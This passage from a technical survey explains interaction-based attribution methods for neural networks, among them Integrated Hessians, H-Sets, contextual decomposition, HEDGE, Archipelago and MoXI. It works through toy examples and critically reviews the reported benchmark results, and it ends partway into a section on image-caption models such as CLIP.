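Anyone who has a network's weights can differentiate the network instead of masking its input. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every pixel value or, for text, every coordinate of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Differentiating again gives the second derivatives that Friedman and Popescu used to define interactions. A more recent approach works without second derivatives. It takes any first-order attribution and measures how one unit's score changes when other units are removed.

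### Integrated Gradients

The slope at the input itself can mislead, because a confident network may hardly respond to small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

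The baseline can be a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

The house-price model shows how this works if size and location vary continuously from 0 to 1. The price, in thousands, is 150 + 100*s* + 50*l* + 100*sl*. The slope in size is 100 + 100*l*, and *l* rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so size scores 150. Location scores 100. These scores equal the Shapley values, so they also don't show the interaction separately.

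The scores depend on the path. If size rose first and location second, size would score 100 and location 150. The 2017 paper argued from a list of axioms that the straight line is the right choice, but other researchers found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of axioms that single out the straight line. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this agreement as support for the method, but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

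### Integrated Hessians

The Integrated Gradients score of one input is itself a differentiable function of all the inputs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore applied the method to its own output, to find how much input *j* contributes to the score of input *i*. For two different inputs, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

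The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Each input also has a main effect $\Gamma_{ii}$, which is its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions with all other inputs. All the entries add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

In the house-price model, the second derivative is 100 everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so the interaction is 25.

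| | with size | with location | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| location | 25 | 75 | 100 |

An additive model with the same first-order scores would have zeros in place of the two 25s, so Integrated Hessians reveals the interaction. But the two entries account for only 50 of the 100 that the model adds for having both advantages, and the other 50 is included in the main effects.

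*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives the same formula by treating attribution as a repeatable operation, like differentiation. The order of the two steps does not matter, and a third step gives scores for triples of features.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate Integrated Hessians with XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. If both are on, the output is 0, the same as at the all-off baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0, just as it does when both are off. The simplest smooth function with these values is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂. When both inputs are on, Integrated Hessians gives each input a main effect of 0.5, because either one alone would raise the output, and gives each of the two interaction entries −0.5, which cancels the main effects.

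The output of a network trained on XOR is usually flat around all four inputs and changes only between them. The Hessian at any of these inputs is then zero, so a method that uses only that Hessian finds no interaction. Integrated Hessians also includes the curvature along the path from the baseline to the input.

Integrated Hessians uses only points on the line between the baseline and the input, so it never runs the model with one unit present and the other absent. For an image with a black baseline, each point is a darker copy of the picture, which avoids the black squares that masking leaves. For text, the points are scaled-down embeddings that don't correspond to real words. The drawback is that two models that agree near the line get identical interactions, even if they respond differently when one unit is missing.

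### Why ReLU networks have no second derivatives

Many networks, including most standard convolutional ones, use the ReLU activation function, max(0, *z*). ReLU is piecewise linear, so a network built from it is too, and the network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Such a network can still contain interactions. For example, max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations of binary inputs, which is an interaction of 1. The function bends only where *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, and its second derivatives don't exist there, so they can't be used to detect the interaction.

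Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger *β* brings the curve closer to ReLU and squeezes the curvature into a narrower, taller spike. In the example, the interaction entry for *x*₁ and *x*₂ approaches 0.17, not zero, as *β* grows. Approximating the integral with a limited number of points can easily miss a narrow spike. Janizek and colleagues prove for a one-layer network that the number of points needed grows at most with *β*². They recommend smoothing partly for this reason, although more smoothing makes the network less like the one in use.

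Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, found that SoftPlus gave noisy interaction patterns. They switched to a different approximation, which replaces the slope of ReLU with

$$h(z)=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z<0\\[8pt]\dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z\ge 0\end{cases}$$

They plot the derivatives of both curves for *τ* = 0.001 but don't measure the noise, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Integrated Hessians also averages the Hessian over a path that crosses many kinks, while H-Sets evaluates it at the image itself, where only neurons with inputs close to zero contribute. The shape and width of the smoothing should matter much more for H-Sets, so SoftPlus may be adequate for Integrated Hessians but poor for H-Sets.

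Some transformers avoid the problem. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, uses the activation function GELU, which is already smooth.

### Speed, accuracy and "this movie was not bad"

Janizek and colleagues timed their method on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. With few features it was slower than the alternatives, but with 500 features it was faster than all except the plain Hessian. Sampling Shapley interactions with 200 samples did not finish and would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. This comparison is out of date because it predates estimators such as SHAP-IQ that use each model call to update the estimates for every pair.

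On artificial data with known interactions, Integrated Hessians was about as accurate as the Shapley interaction index. Its rank correlation with the true interactions in individual cases was 0.99 when the true function was a sum of products, compared with 0.01 for the plain Hessian. When the function was a sum of minima and maxima, the correlation was only 0.31, though this was still the best result.

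For text, Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network they had trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" interacted positively. The convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". DistilBERT was also more accurate overall (91% against 82%). The researchers suggest negation as one reason for the gap, but a single sentence can't establish that. The convolutional network's filters cover three and eight words, so its design did not prevent it from learning "not bad".

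Janizek and colleagues also added negative adjectives one at a time, from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". DistilBERT was already 99.8% confident after the first adjective, and the interactions between adjectives became more positive as more were added. These positive interactions reflect redundancy among adjectives that lower the score. Other interactions made less sense, such as a negative one for "better suited". They suggest that the training data may be too limited, or that pairwise interactions can't capture what the model does.

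### H-Sets: from interacting pixels to regions

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and its full Hessian has about 23 billion entries. Mehrotra and colleagues compute only a few rows of it. Their method, H-Sets, works in these steps:

1. Segment Anything divides the image into regions.
2. Within a region, the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score becomes the seed.
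3. One row of the Hessian gives the second derivative between the seed and every other pixel. Pixels whose value exceeds a threshold join the seed's set.
4. If the set has room left, the most strongly interacting new members serve as further seeds, until the set reaches 2,000 features (3,000 for pictures of birds).
5. The method moves on to other regions until it has five sets.

Starting from pairs is justified because if a large set interacts, so does every pair within it. But every pair in a set can interact without the whole set interacting, as in *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₃, which has no three-way interaction. The threshold also keeps only positive second derivatives, so it misses strong negative interactions.

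To score a set, H-Sets changes its pixels together. For a subset *T* of the set, let $\hat a_T$ be the direction from the baseline to the image in the pixels of *T* alone, scaled to length 1. The score of the subset is

$$\int_0^1\Big|\nabla f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot\hat a_T\Big|\,d\alpha$$

and the score of the whole set adds this up over randomly drawn subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues describe these quantities as Harsanyi dividends (Möbius coefficients), but nothing here subtracts the effects of smaller subsets. In the additive model *x*₁ + *x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1, the pair would score 1.41 although its Möbius coefficient is 0. Interactions therefore help to decide which pixels form a set, but the set's score measures their overall influence.

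Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs and on CUB, a collection of bird pictures, using 1,000 correctly classified images. Their main measure, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps, fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from the surroundings, and averages the fall in the model's output, so a higher score is better. The table includes DeepLIFT, a first-order method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

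| Images and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Best earlier interaction method | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
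| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beats the earlier interaction methods on all eight rows, often by a small margin. DeepLIFT, which scores single pixels rather than interactions, does better than H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. The maps from H-Sets are also very sparse, largely because five sets of 2,000 features cover at most 7% of the input values.

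The segmenter matters a good deal for some networks. Replacing Segment Anything with an older algorithm, Quickshift, lowered the ROAD score for ResNet on ImageNet from 0.26 to 0.21, and using no segments lowered it to 0.18. On the bird pictures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet each scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower without segments, which put H-Sets below plain Integrated Gradients. The other four combinations of network and dataset changed by 0.02 or less. Even with segments, H-Sets can highlight regions that aren't meaningful objects, as it did with a decoy patch that a digit classifier had learned to rely on.

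The choice of seed has a similar effect. Choosing seeds at random within the segments lowered the score for VGG on birds from 0.65 to 0.50, but moving the Hessian threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8 made almost no difference. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that the score depends mostly on the first-order seeds and the segments. Keeping both but filling each set with the pixels nearest to the seed would test this.

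H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image on ImageNet, while Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second. Mehrotra and colleagues have not adapted H-Sets to vision transformers.

### HETA: second derivatives in a first-order score

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to score single tokens in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. To explain the next token a language model produces, HETA gives each input token a curvature term and a term for how much masking the token changes the prediction. It adds the two and multiplies the sum by an estimate of how much attention flows from the token to the output.

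Multiplying the Hessian by random vectors gives the curvature term without building the whole matrix. However, HETA keeps only the second derivatives within each token's embedding and drops those between tokens, which capture the interactions. It therefore produces a first-order attribution that responds to curvature.

HETA had the highest scores in all the main comparisons, but one of them is hard to interpret. That comparison used passages that join an irrelevant story to the text containing the answer, and the score is the share of attribution on the relevant text minus the share on the story. The paper says the shares add up to 1, so the score shouldn't exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and memory-intensive on long texts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they computed second derivatives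 in only the last six layers.

### Meta-attributions

Integrated Hessians put half of the house-price interaction into the main effects. Baniecki and colleagues show how this leakage arises and propose a way to prevent it. Their example is *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², with zeros as the baseline. For *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, the output is 10. The first term contributes 1. The other 9 is all interaction, because the second term is zero if either input is zero. Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 4 and *x*₂ a score of 6.

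Integrated Hessians splits up the score of *x*₁ by moving both inputs from zero to their final values. As *x*₁ grows, its score rises partly because of the interaction, but the method credits the whole rise to *x*₁. Baniecki and colleagues instead keep *x*₁ at its actual value and remove only *x*₂. The score of *x*₁ then falls from 4 to 1, so 1 is its individual effect and 3 is the influence of *x*₂ on it. Removing *x*₁ lowers the score of *x*₂ from 6 to 0, so all 6 come from *x*₁.

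With more than two units, the influence depends on which others are present, and the method averages over them with the Shapley formula. The players are all units except *i*, and the payout is the attribution of *i*:

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\Big[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\Big]$$

Here $\phi_i(S)$ is the attribution of unit *i* when the mask keeps only the units in *S*. The individual effect of *i* is $\phi_i(\{i\})$. This effect and the influences of all other units add up to the original attribution of *i*.

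The formula works for any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. It doesn't use second derivatives, so ReLU networks don't need smoothing. For max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) with both inputs on, Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5, and removing either input reduces the other's score to 0. The meta-attributions are therefore 0.5 in each direction, with no individual effects. Like all masking methods, this one depends on what replaces the removed units.

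The table applies several versions to *f*. Gradient × input multiplies the slope at the input by the input's value.

| Method | *x*₁ alone | *x*₂ alone | *x*₂ on *x*₁ | *x*₁ on *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

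All three meta-attributions isolate the individual effects correctly, but their directional scores differ even though the model is the same in every row. Integrated Gradients gives *x*₂ twice as much credit for the interaction because *x*₂ is squared, and the two directions reflect this split. With Shapley values, the two directions are always equal, and each is half of the Shapley-Taylor index. A directed score therefore describes how one unit affects another's attribution under a particular method, and does not show that one input acts on the other inside the model. The last row shows that the total equals the output only if the original attributions add up to it.

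For "not really bad", the method splits the Shapley value of "bad", which is 0, into an individual effect of −4, an influence of +4.5 from "not" and an influence of −0.5 from "really".

### Token interactions in Gemma 3

Baniecki and colleagues tried the method on Google's Gemma 3 language models, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They computed attributions with AttnLRP, which passes the output score backward through the network's layers, and averaged them over up to 100 generated tokens. They estimated the interactions from 32 masks for each prompt token after the first, so a 40-token prompt requires 1,248 masks, each with a new attribution.

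One prompt asks whether a recipe with "honey butter" suits a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the interactions also linked "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". Another prompt asks the model to classify a scan report that finds no pulmonary embolism. The attribution of "pulmonary" was higher when "embolism" was present, but removing "pulmonary" would have raised the attribution of "embolism". One of the strongest interactions in that prompt joined "class" and "ify", which are two pieces of one word.

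Baniecki and colleagues used 21 prompts, each with two to four token pairs that people had marked as interacting, such as "not bad" and "false positive". They measured how many of these pairs ranked among each method's top 15%. AttnLRP doesn't score pairs, so they added the signed scores of the two tokens and took the absolute value. This puts AttnLRP at a disadvantage on pairs whose scores cancel, which was deliberate because first-order methods cannot detect such pairs. They found no significant differences between model sizes, but instruction-tuned models did differ from those that were only pretrained, perhaps because the latter failed to understand some prompts. They call the language-model analysis a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would also have to remove and restore token pairs and record how the output changes.

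## Finding interacting regions and phrases

Even a 40-word review has 780 pairs of words, too many for most people to read in a table. Some methods instead return a few groups, or a tree that shows how small groups combine into larger ones. Many join only neighbours, because the words of a phrase and the parts of an object are usually next to each other.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores any phrase in a sentence without masking a word. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) designed it in *Beyond Word Importance* for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was common for text before transformers. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries information forward in two vectors, the cell state *c* and the hidden state *h*. At every word, CD splits both vectors into a part *β* that comes only from the chosen phrase and a part *γ* that involves anything else.

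The cell state changes at word *t* by the rule

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vector *g* holds the proposed new content, the gate *i* sets how much of it enters, and the gate *f* sets how much of the old content stays. All three depend on the current word and on the previous hidden state, so the products are a place where words interact.

Take one entry of the product of *i* and *g*. Suppose *i* is 0.7, with 0.5 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest of the sentence, and *g* is 0.2, with 0.6 from the phrase and −0.4 from the rest. Multiplying out gives four terms:

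| | *g* from phrase (0.6) | *g* from rest (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| *i* from phrase (0.5) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| *i* from rest (0.2) | 0.12 | −0.08 |

CD assigns only the 0.30 to *β*. The other three terms add up to −0.16 and go to *γ*. Interactions within the phrase therefore count towards its score, and interactions with outside words don't. (The full rule also handles the constant terms, or biases.)

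Splitting *i* and *g* themselves takes another step, because each is a curved function of a sum. CD gives every term in the sum its average effect over all orders of adding the terms, which is a small Shapley calculation. With two terms, the share of *y*₁ in tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) is

$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

After the last word, the network's output layer converts *β* into the phrase's contribution to the logit.

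Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people rated every phrase. They selected reviews where a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Integrated Gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative. CD separated positive from negative phrases best, with a gap between the two distributions of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for the next-best method. They also measured negation by taking the score of "not" and the negated phrase together, then subtracting their separate scores. The results for phrases like "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" fell at opposite ends of the range.

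Both tests use human judgements of the phrases, so a correct explanation would lose points wherever the LSTM itself misreads a phrase.

### Merging upward into a tree

CD needs someone to choose the phrase, and a 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) automated the choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) and extended CD to convolutional networks. At a ReLU, for example, the group's part becomes ReLU(*β*), and the rest of the activation goes to *γ*.

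ACD starts by computing the CD score of each word or image region and adds the highest-scoring ones to the tree. It then tries enlarging each chosen group by one adjacent word or region, and ranks the enlargements by how much they raise the CD score. It adds the best enlargements to the tree and repeats the process until the tree covers the sentence.

The rise in score includes the added unit's own effect. In a purely additive model, adding a unit worth 3 raises the score by 3, even though the unit interacts with nothing. Two units that merge early may therefore not interact. Checking for an interaction requires comparing the group's score with the sum of its units' individual scores.

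In one photograph that a network labelled "puck", the puck and a hockey player's skates first formed separate groups. Their score favoured "puck" over the other leading classes only after the two groups merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for pucks.

They also asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. The less accurate network was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled. On ImageNet photographs, ACD was the only method with which the students did better than guessing, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant. On film reviews, ACD was not significantly better than CD without the tree either, so there is little evidence that the tree helps people.

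### Removing the influence of surrounding words

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) objected that CD's phrase scores still depend on the rest of the sentence. Under the tanh formula, for example, a phrase that contributes 1 gets a share of 0.48 if the other words also contribute 1, but 0.76 if they contribute −1. ACD's rule for ReLU avoids this, but its scores still depend on context because ACD divides each layer's bias in proportion to the activations from the phrase and from the rest.

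This distorts the interactions, because if the score of "bad" already includes part of the effect of "not", subtracting it from the score of the whole phrase gives the wrong answer. Plain occlusion, which removes a phrase and records the change in score, has the same problem. Removing "bad" from "not really bad" lowers the score from 4 to −1, so occlusion gives "bad" a score of +5.

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over other contexts. Their sampling and occlusion method (SOC) replaces the words around the phrase with alternatives from a language model. For each replacement, it runs the classifier with the phrase present and with padding tokens in its place:

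$$\phi(\mathbf p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(\mathbf p,\mathbf c_k,\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf 0,\mathbf c_k,\mathbf r)\big]$$

Here **p** is the phrase, **c**ₖ the *k*-th of *K* samples of neighbouring words, **r** the unchanged, more distant words, and **0** the padding. In the experiments, the method resampled ten neighbouring words and *K* was 20, so each phrase took 40 model calls.

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. At each activation function *σ*, with input *h* and the phrase's part of that input *β*, SCD computes the phrase's new part by averaging *σ*(*h*) − *σ*(*h* − *β*) over the values of *h* from the sampled sentences.

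The table gives the correlation between each method's phrase scores and the human ratings in the Treebank. GradSHAP is a first-order method that combines Integrated Gradients with SHAP.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
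| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone works as well as SOC and needs no language model. SOC has a clear advantage only on BERT, where CD and ACD do badly.

Because an SOC score averages over contexts, it describes a phrase's usual effect in similar sentences, which may differ from its effect in the sentence being explained. Jin and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as a global explanation used to explain individual predictions.

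### HEDGE: splitting from the top down

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build the tree in the opposite direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span in two where the two sides interact least. It measures interaction with the Shapley interaction index, treating the current spans as the units. To save model calls, HEDGE varies only two neighbouring spans as context, so each possible cut needs at most 16 masks.

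"Not really bad" has two possible first cuts:

| Cut | Interaction |
|---|---|
| not / really bad | 4 + 1 + 6 + 0 = 11 |
| not really / bad | 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 9 |

HEDGE first splits "not really bad" before "bad", then separates "not" from "really", whose interaction is 1.5. It scores each span by running the model on that span alone and subtracting the highest score of any other class from the predicted class's score. "Not really" scores −1 and "bad" scores −4, but the whole phrase scores 4, so the tree shows that combining them reverses the sentiment.

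The rule, as Chen and colleagues write it, picks the lowest interaction rather than the one closest to zero, so it would cut first between two spans with a strong negative interaction.

They compared merging upward with splitting downward on "a waste of good performance". Merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, while splitting found the phrase "waste of good" at an intermediate step. Their explanation is that estimates are least accurate at the bottom of the tree because it has the most units, and merging upward carries those errors into every later step.

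HEDGE's main experiment deleted the 20% of words that each method scored highest in long film reviews. BERT's probability for its original label fell by 0.41 with HEDGE's scores and by 0.36 with sampled Shapley values, the next best method. This tests the single-word scores, which don't depend on how HEDGE builds the tree.

A second test, which does involve the phrases, moves the words of the top-scoring span to random places in the text. On short reviews, this lowered the LSTM's probability by 0.020 for HEDGE's spans and 0.015 for ACD's, a very small difference. BERT's probability fell by 0.124, which suggests that it relies more on word order than the LSTM does.

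### Archipelago: joining pairs into islands

Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, works on superpixels as well as words and does not require the members of a group to be adjacent. Its first part, ArchDetect, computes the interaction of each pair in two contexts, once with all other units present and once with none. In the notation of discrete derivatives, with *N* the set of all units, the strength of a pair is

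$$\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Big[\Delta_{ij}\big(N\setminus\{i,j\}\big)^2+\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)^2\Big]$$

The user decides how many of the strongest pairs to keep. ArchDetect joins pairs that share a unit, which leaves separate groups, or islands, and some single units. The second part, ArchAttribute, scores each island *I* by showing it alone against the baseline:

$$\phi(I)=v(I)-v(\emptyset)$$

For "not really bad", the calculation is:

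| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| not+bad | 8 | 11 | (64 + 121)/2 = 92.5 |
| not+really | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| really+bad | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Keeping two pairs joins all three words into one island with a score of 4. Keeping one pair gives the island "not+bad" with a score of 3 and leaves "really" alone with a score of 0. These scores add up to 3 rather than 4 because "really" interacts with the other two words.

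An island's score includes its members' individual effects, so it does not measure interaction alone. Tsang and colleagues chose this deliberately. Redundant words such as "bad" and "awful" interact positively in a negative review, but most people would expect an explanation to mark the pair as negative, as ArchAttribute does.

Squaring keeps opposite signs from cancelling. In the three-way majority vote, where every Shapley interaction is zero, each pair gets a strength of 1. But ArchDetect can still miss interactions because it checks only two contexts. If a network recognises an object from any three of its five parts, a pair of parts makes no joint difference when the other three are all absent or all present, so ArchDetect returns zero for every pair. Yet each pair does interact when one or two of the other parts are present. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed cases are unlikely,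 an assumption this network would violate.

A test on ResNet152 measured how well ArchAttribute's scores distinguished regions that belong to the predicted object from other regions. Using only each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores, ArchAttribute reached 0.92 and Integrated Gradients 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test supplied the regions, so it does not measure how well ArchDetect finds islands. It also penalises a correct explanation of a network that relies on the background.

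### MoXI: adding and removing patches

MoXI, by Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, looks for one small group of image patches that is enough for the prediction. It starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch that raises the model's confidence most. If *S* is the group so far, the gain from adding patch *b* is

$$v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)=\underbrace{v(\{b\})-v(\emptyset)}_{\text{patch alone}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(\{b\})+v(\emptyset)}_{\text{interaction with the group}}$$

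Sumiyasu and colleagues call the two terms the self-context Shapley value and the self-context interaction, because they involve only the patch and the group, with everything else absent. Using these terms avoids averaging over all contexts.

One of their test tasks shows why the second term helps. The correct output is the sum of the distinct digits in a picture, so repeated digits count once. With the digits 9, 9, 4 and 1, the Shapley values are 4.5, 4.5, 4 and 1, so choosing the top two selects both nines, for a sum of 9. MoXI also takes a 9 first. The second 9 has an interaction of −9 with the first and adds nothing, so MoXI chooses the 4 and reaches 13.

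Ranking all 196 patches would take 19,306 calls, but MoXI stops when the model predicts the right class, which took a median of six steps, or 1,161 calls. A second version starts from the full image and removes patches until the prediction changes. The two versions can choose different patches. For a picture of a duck, the adding version chose patches of both the duck and the sea, while the removing version chose only the duck.

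On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a small vision transformer classified 90% correctly when given only the first 4% of patches that MoXI chose, compared with 25% when given the patches with the highest Shapley values. But MoXI picks patches by how much they raise the model's confidence, so it should do well on this measure. Covering MoXI's patches with noise or fog, which MoXI does not optimise for, also reduced accuracy faster than covering the patches chosen by the other methods.

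Mehrotra and colleagues compared MoXI and Archipelago more independently when they tested H-Sets on convolutional networks. MoXI had a higher ROAD score than Archipelago on seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. On bird pictures, Archipelago's score fell as low as 0.06 while MoXI's never fell below 0.55, though plain Integrated Gradients beat both on three of the four networks.

### Use with transformers and language models

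| Method | Access it needs | Models in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CD, ACD | internals, with a rule for each type of layer | LSTMs, convolutional networks, BERT |
| SCD | internals and a language model for sampling | LSTMs, BERT |
| SOC | outputs and a language model for sampling | LSTMs, BERT |
| HEDGE | outputs | LSTMs, convolutional networks, BERT |
| Archipelago | outputs | BERT, ResNet152 |
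| MoXI | outputs, and control over which patches enter | small vision transformers, ResNet-18 |

The text experiments go no further than BERT classifiers. Methods that need only a model's outputs could also run on a current language model, using the log-probability of its answer as the score. For long prompts, the main obstacle is the number of model calls. ArchDetect needs about a million calls for 1,000 units, far more than SPEX. Using 60 sentences or documents as the units reduces this to 3,662 calls.

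### Where grouping fails

Groups of adjacent words can't represent an interaction between distant ones. "Not" and "bad" have by far the strongest interaction in "not really bad", but ACD and HEDGE can't group them without including "really". If the two words were further apart, the group would have to include everything between them. Jin and colleagues found that SOC stopped improving once it resampled enough neighbours, which supports the assumption that distant words rarely interact. But their evidence comes from short reviews, and answering a question from two documents requires combining text that may be pages apart.

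*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) drops the requirement that words be adjacent. It measures the interaction of two sets of words by how much one set changes the other's attribution, much as meta-attributions do. A text of *n* words takes about *n*² attributions, each of which may need many model calls. *PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for ignoring interactions between separated words and the 2022 method for being slow.

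Overlapping interactions are a problem even without the adjacency rule. Suppose a model computes *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃, and all three inputs are 1. Archipelago joins them into a single island with a score of 2, which hides that *x*₁ and *x*₃ do not interact. A tree that first joins *x*₁ and *x*₂ never shows *x*₂ and *x*₃ as a group. As the user keeps more pairs, Archipelago's islands tend to merge until one covers most of the image.

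Most of these searches are also greedy, meaning they take the best available step and never undo it. If MoXI's adding version searched for praise in "not really bad", it would start with "really", because that word scores 0 alone while the others score −1 and −4. It would then add "not", bringing the score to −1. The best pair, "not" and "bad", scores 3, but MoXI can't reach it after starting with "really". HEDGE splits text instead of adding words, but it has the same weakness, because two words separated by an early cut never share a smaller span again.

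MoXI could avoid this mistake by starting with the best pair of patches instead of the best single patch. That first step alone would take one model call for every pair, and the method could still miss a group of three patches that matter only together.

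## Interactions between an image and its caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a separate text encoder does the same for the caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is calculated by scaling each to length 1, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. Models built this way, called dual encoders, suit image search because a database can store its pictures' embeddings in advance and compare each new query with them.

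Every product in the sum has one factor from the image and one from the caption. A first-order attribution can show which patches and words matter, but not which word matched which patch. For example, suppose an image has a dog patch and a ball patch, and its caption has the words "dog" and "ball". One model adds 1 to the score for each correct match. Another adds 1 for the dog patch with "ball" and 1 for the ball patch with "dog". The first-order attributions would be the same for both models.

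| Removed | Correct model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 2 |
| any one patch or word | 1 | 1 |
| dog patch and "dog" | 1 | 0 |
| dog patch and "ball" | 0 | 1 |

All four Shapley values are 0.5 in both models, but the interaction between the dog patch and "dog" differs. It is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 in the correct model and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the swapped one.

### Forerunners: BiLRP and InteractionLIME

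Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, worked on models that compare two inputs of the same kind, such as two images. Their method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward pass that AttnLRP adapts to transformers. BiLRP runs LRP separately for each coordinate of the embedding, once for each input. It then multiplies every score in one map by every score in the other, and adds up the results over the coordinates:

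$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_{k}\text{LRP}(\phi_k,x)\otimes\text{LRP}(\phi_k,x')$$

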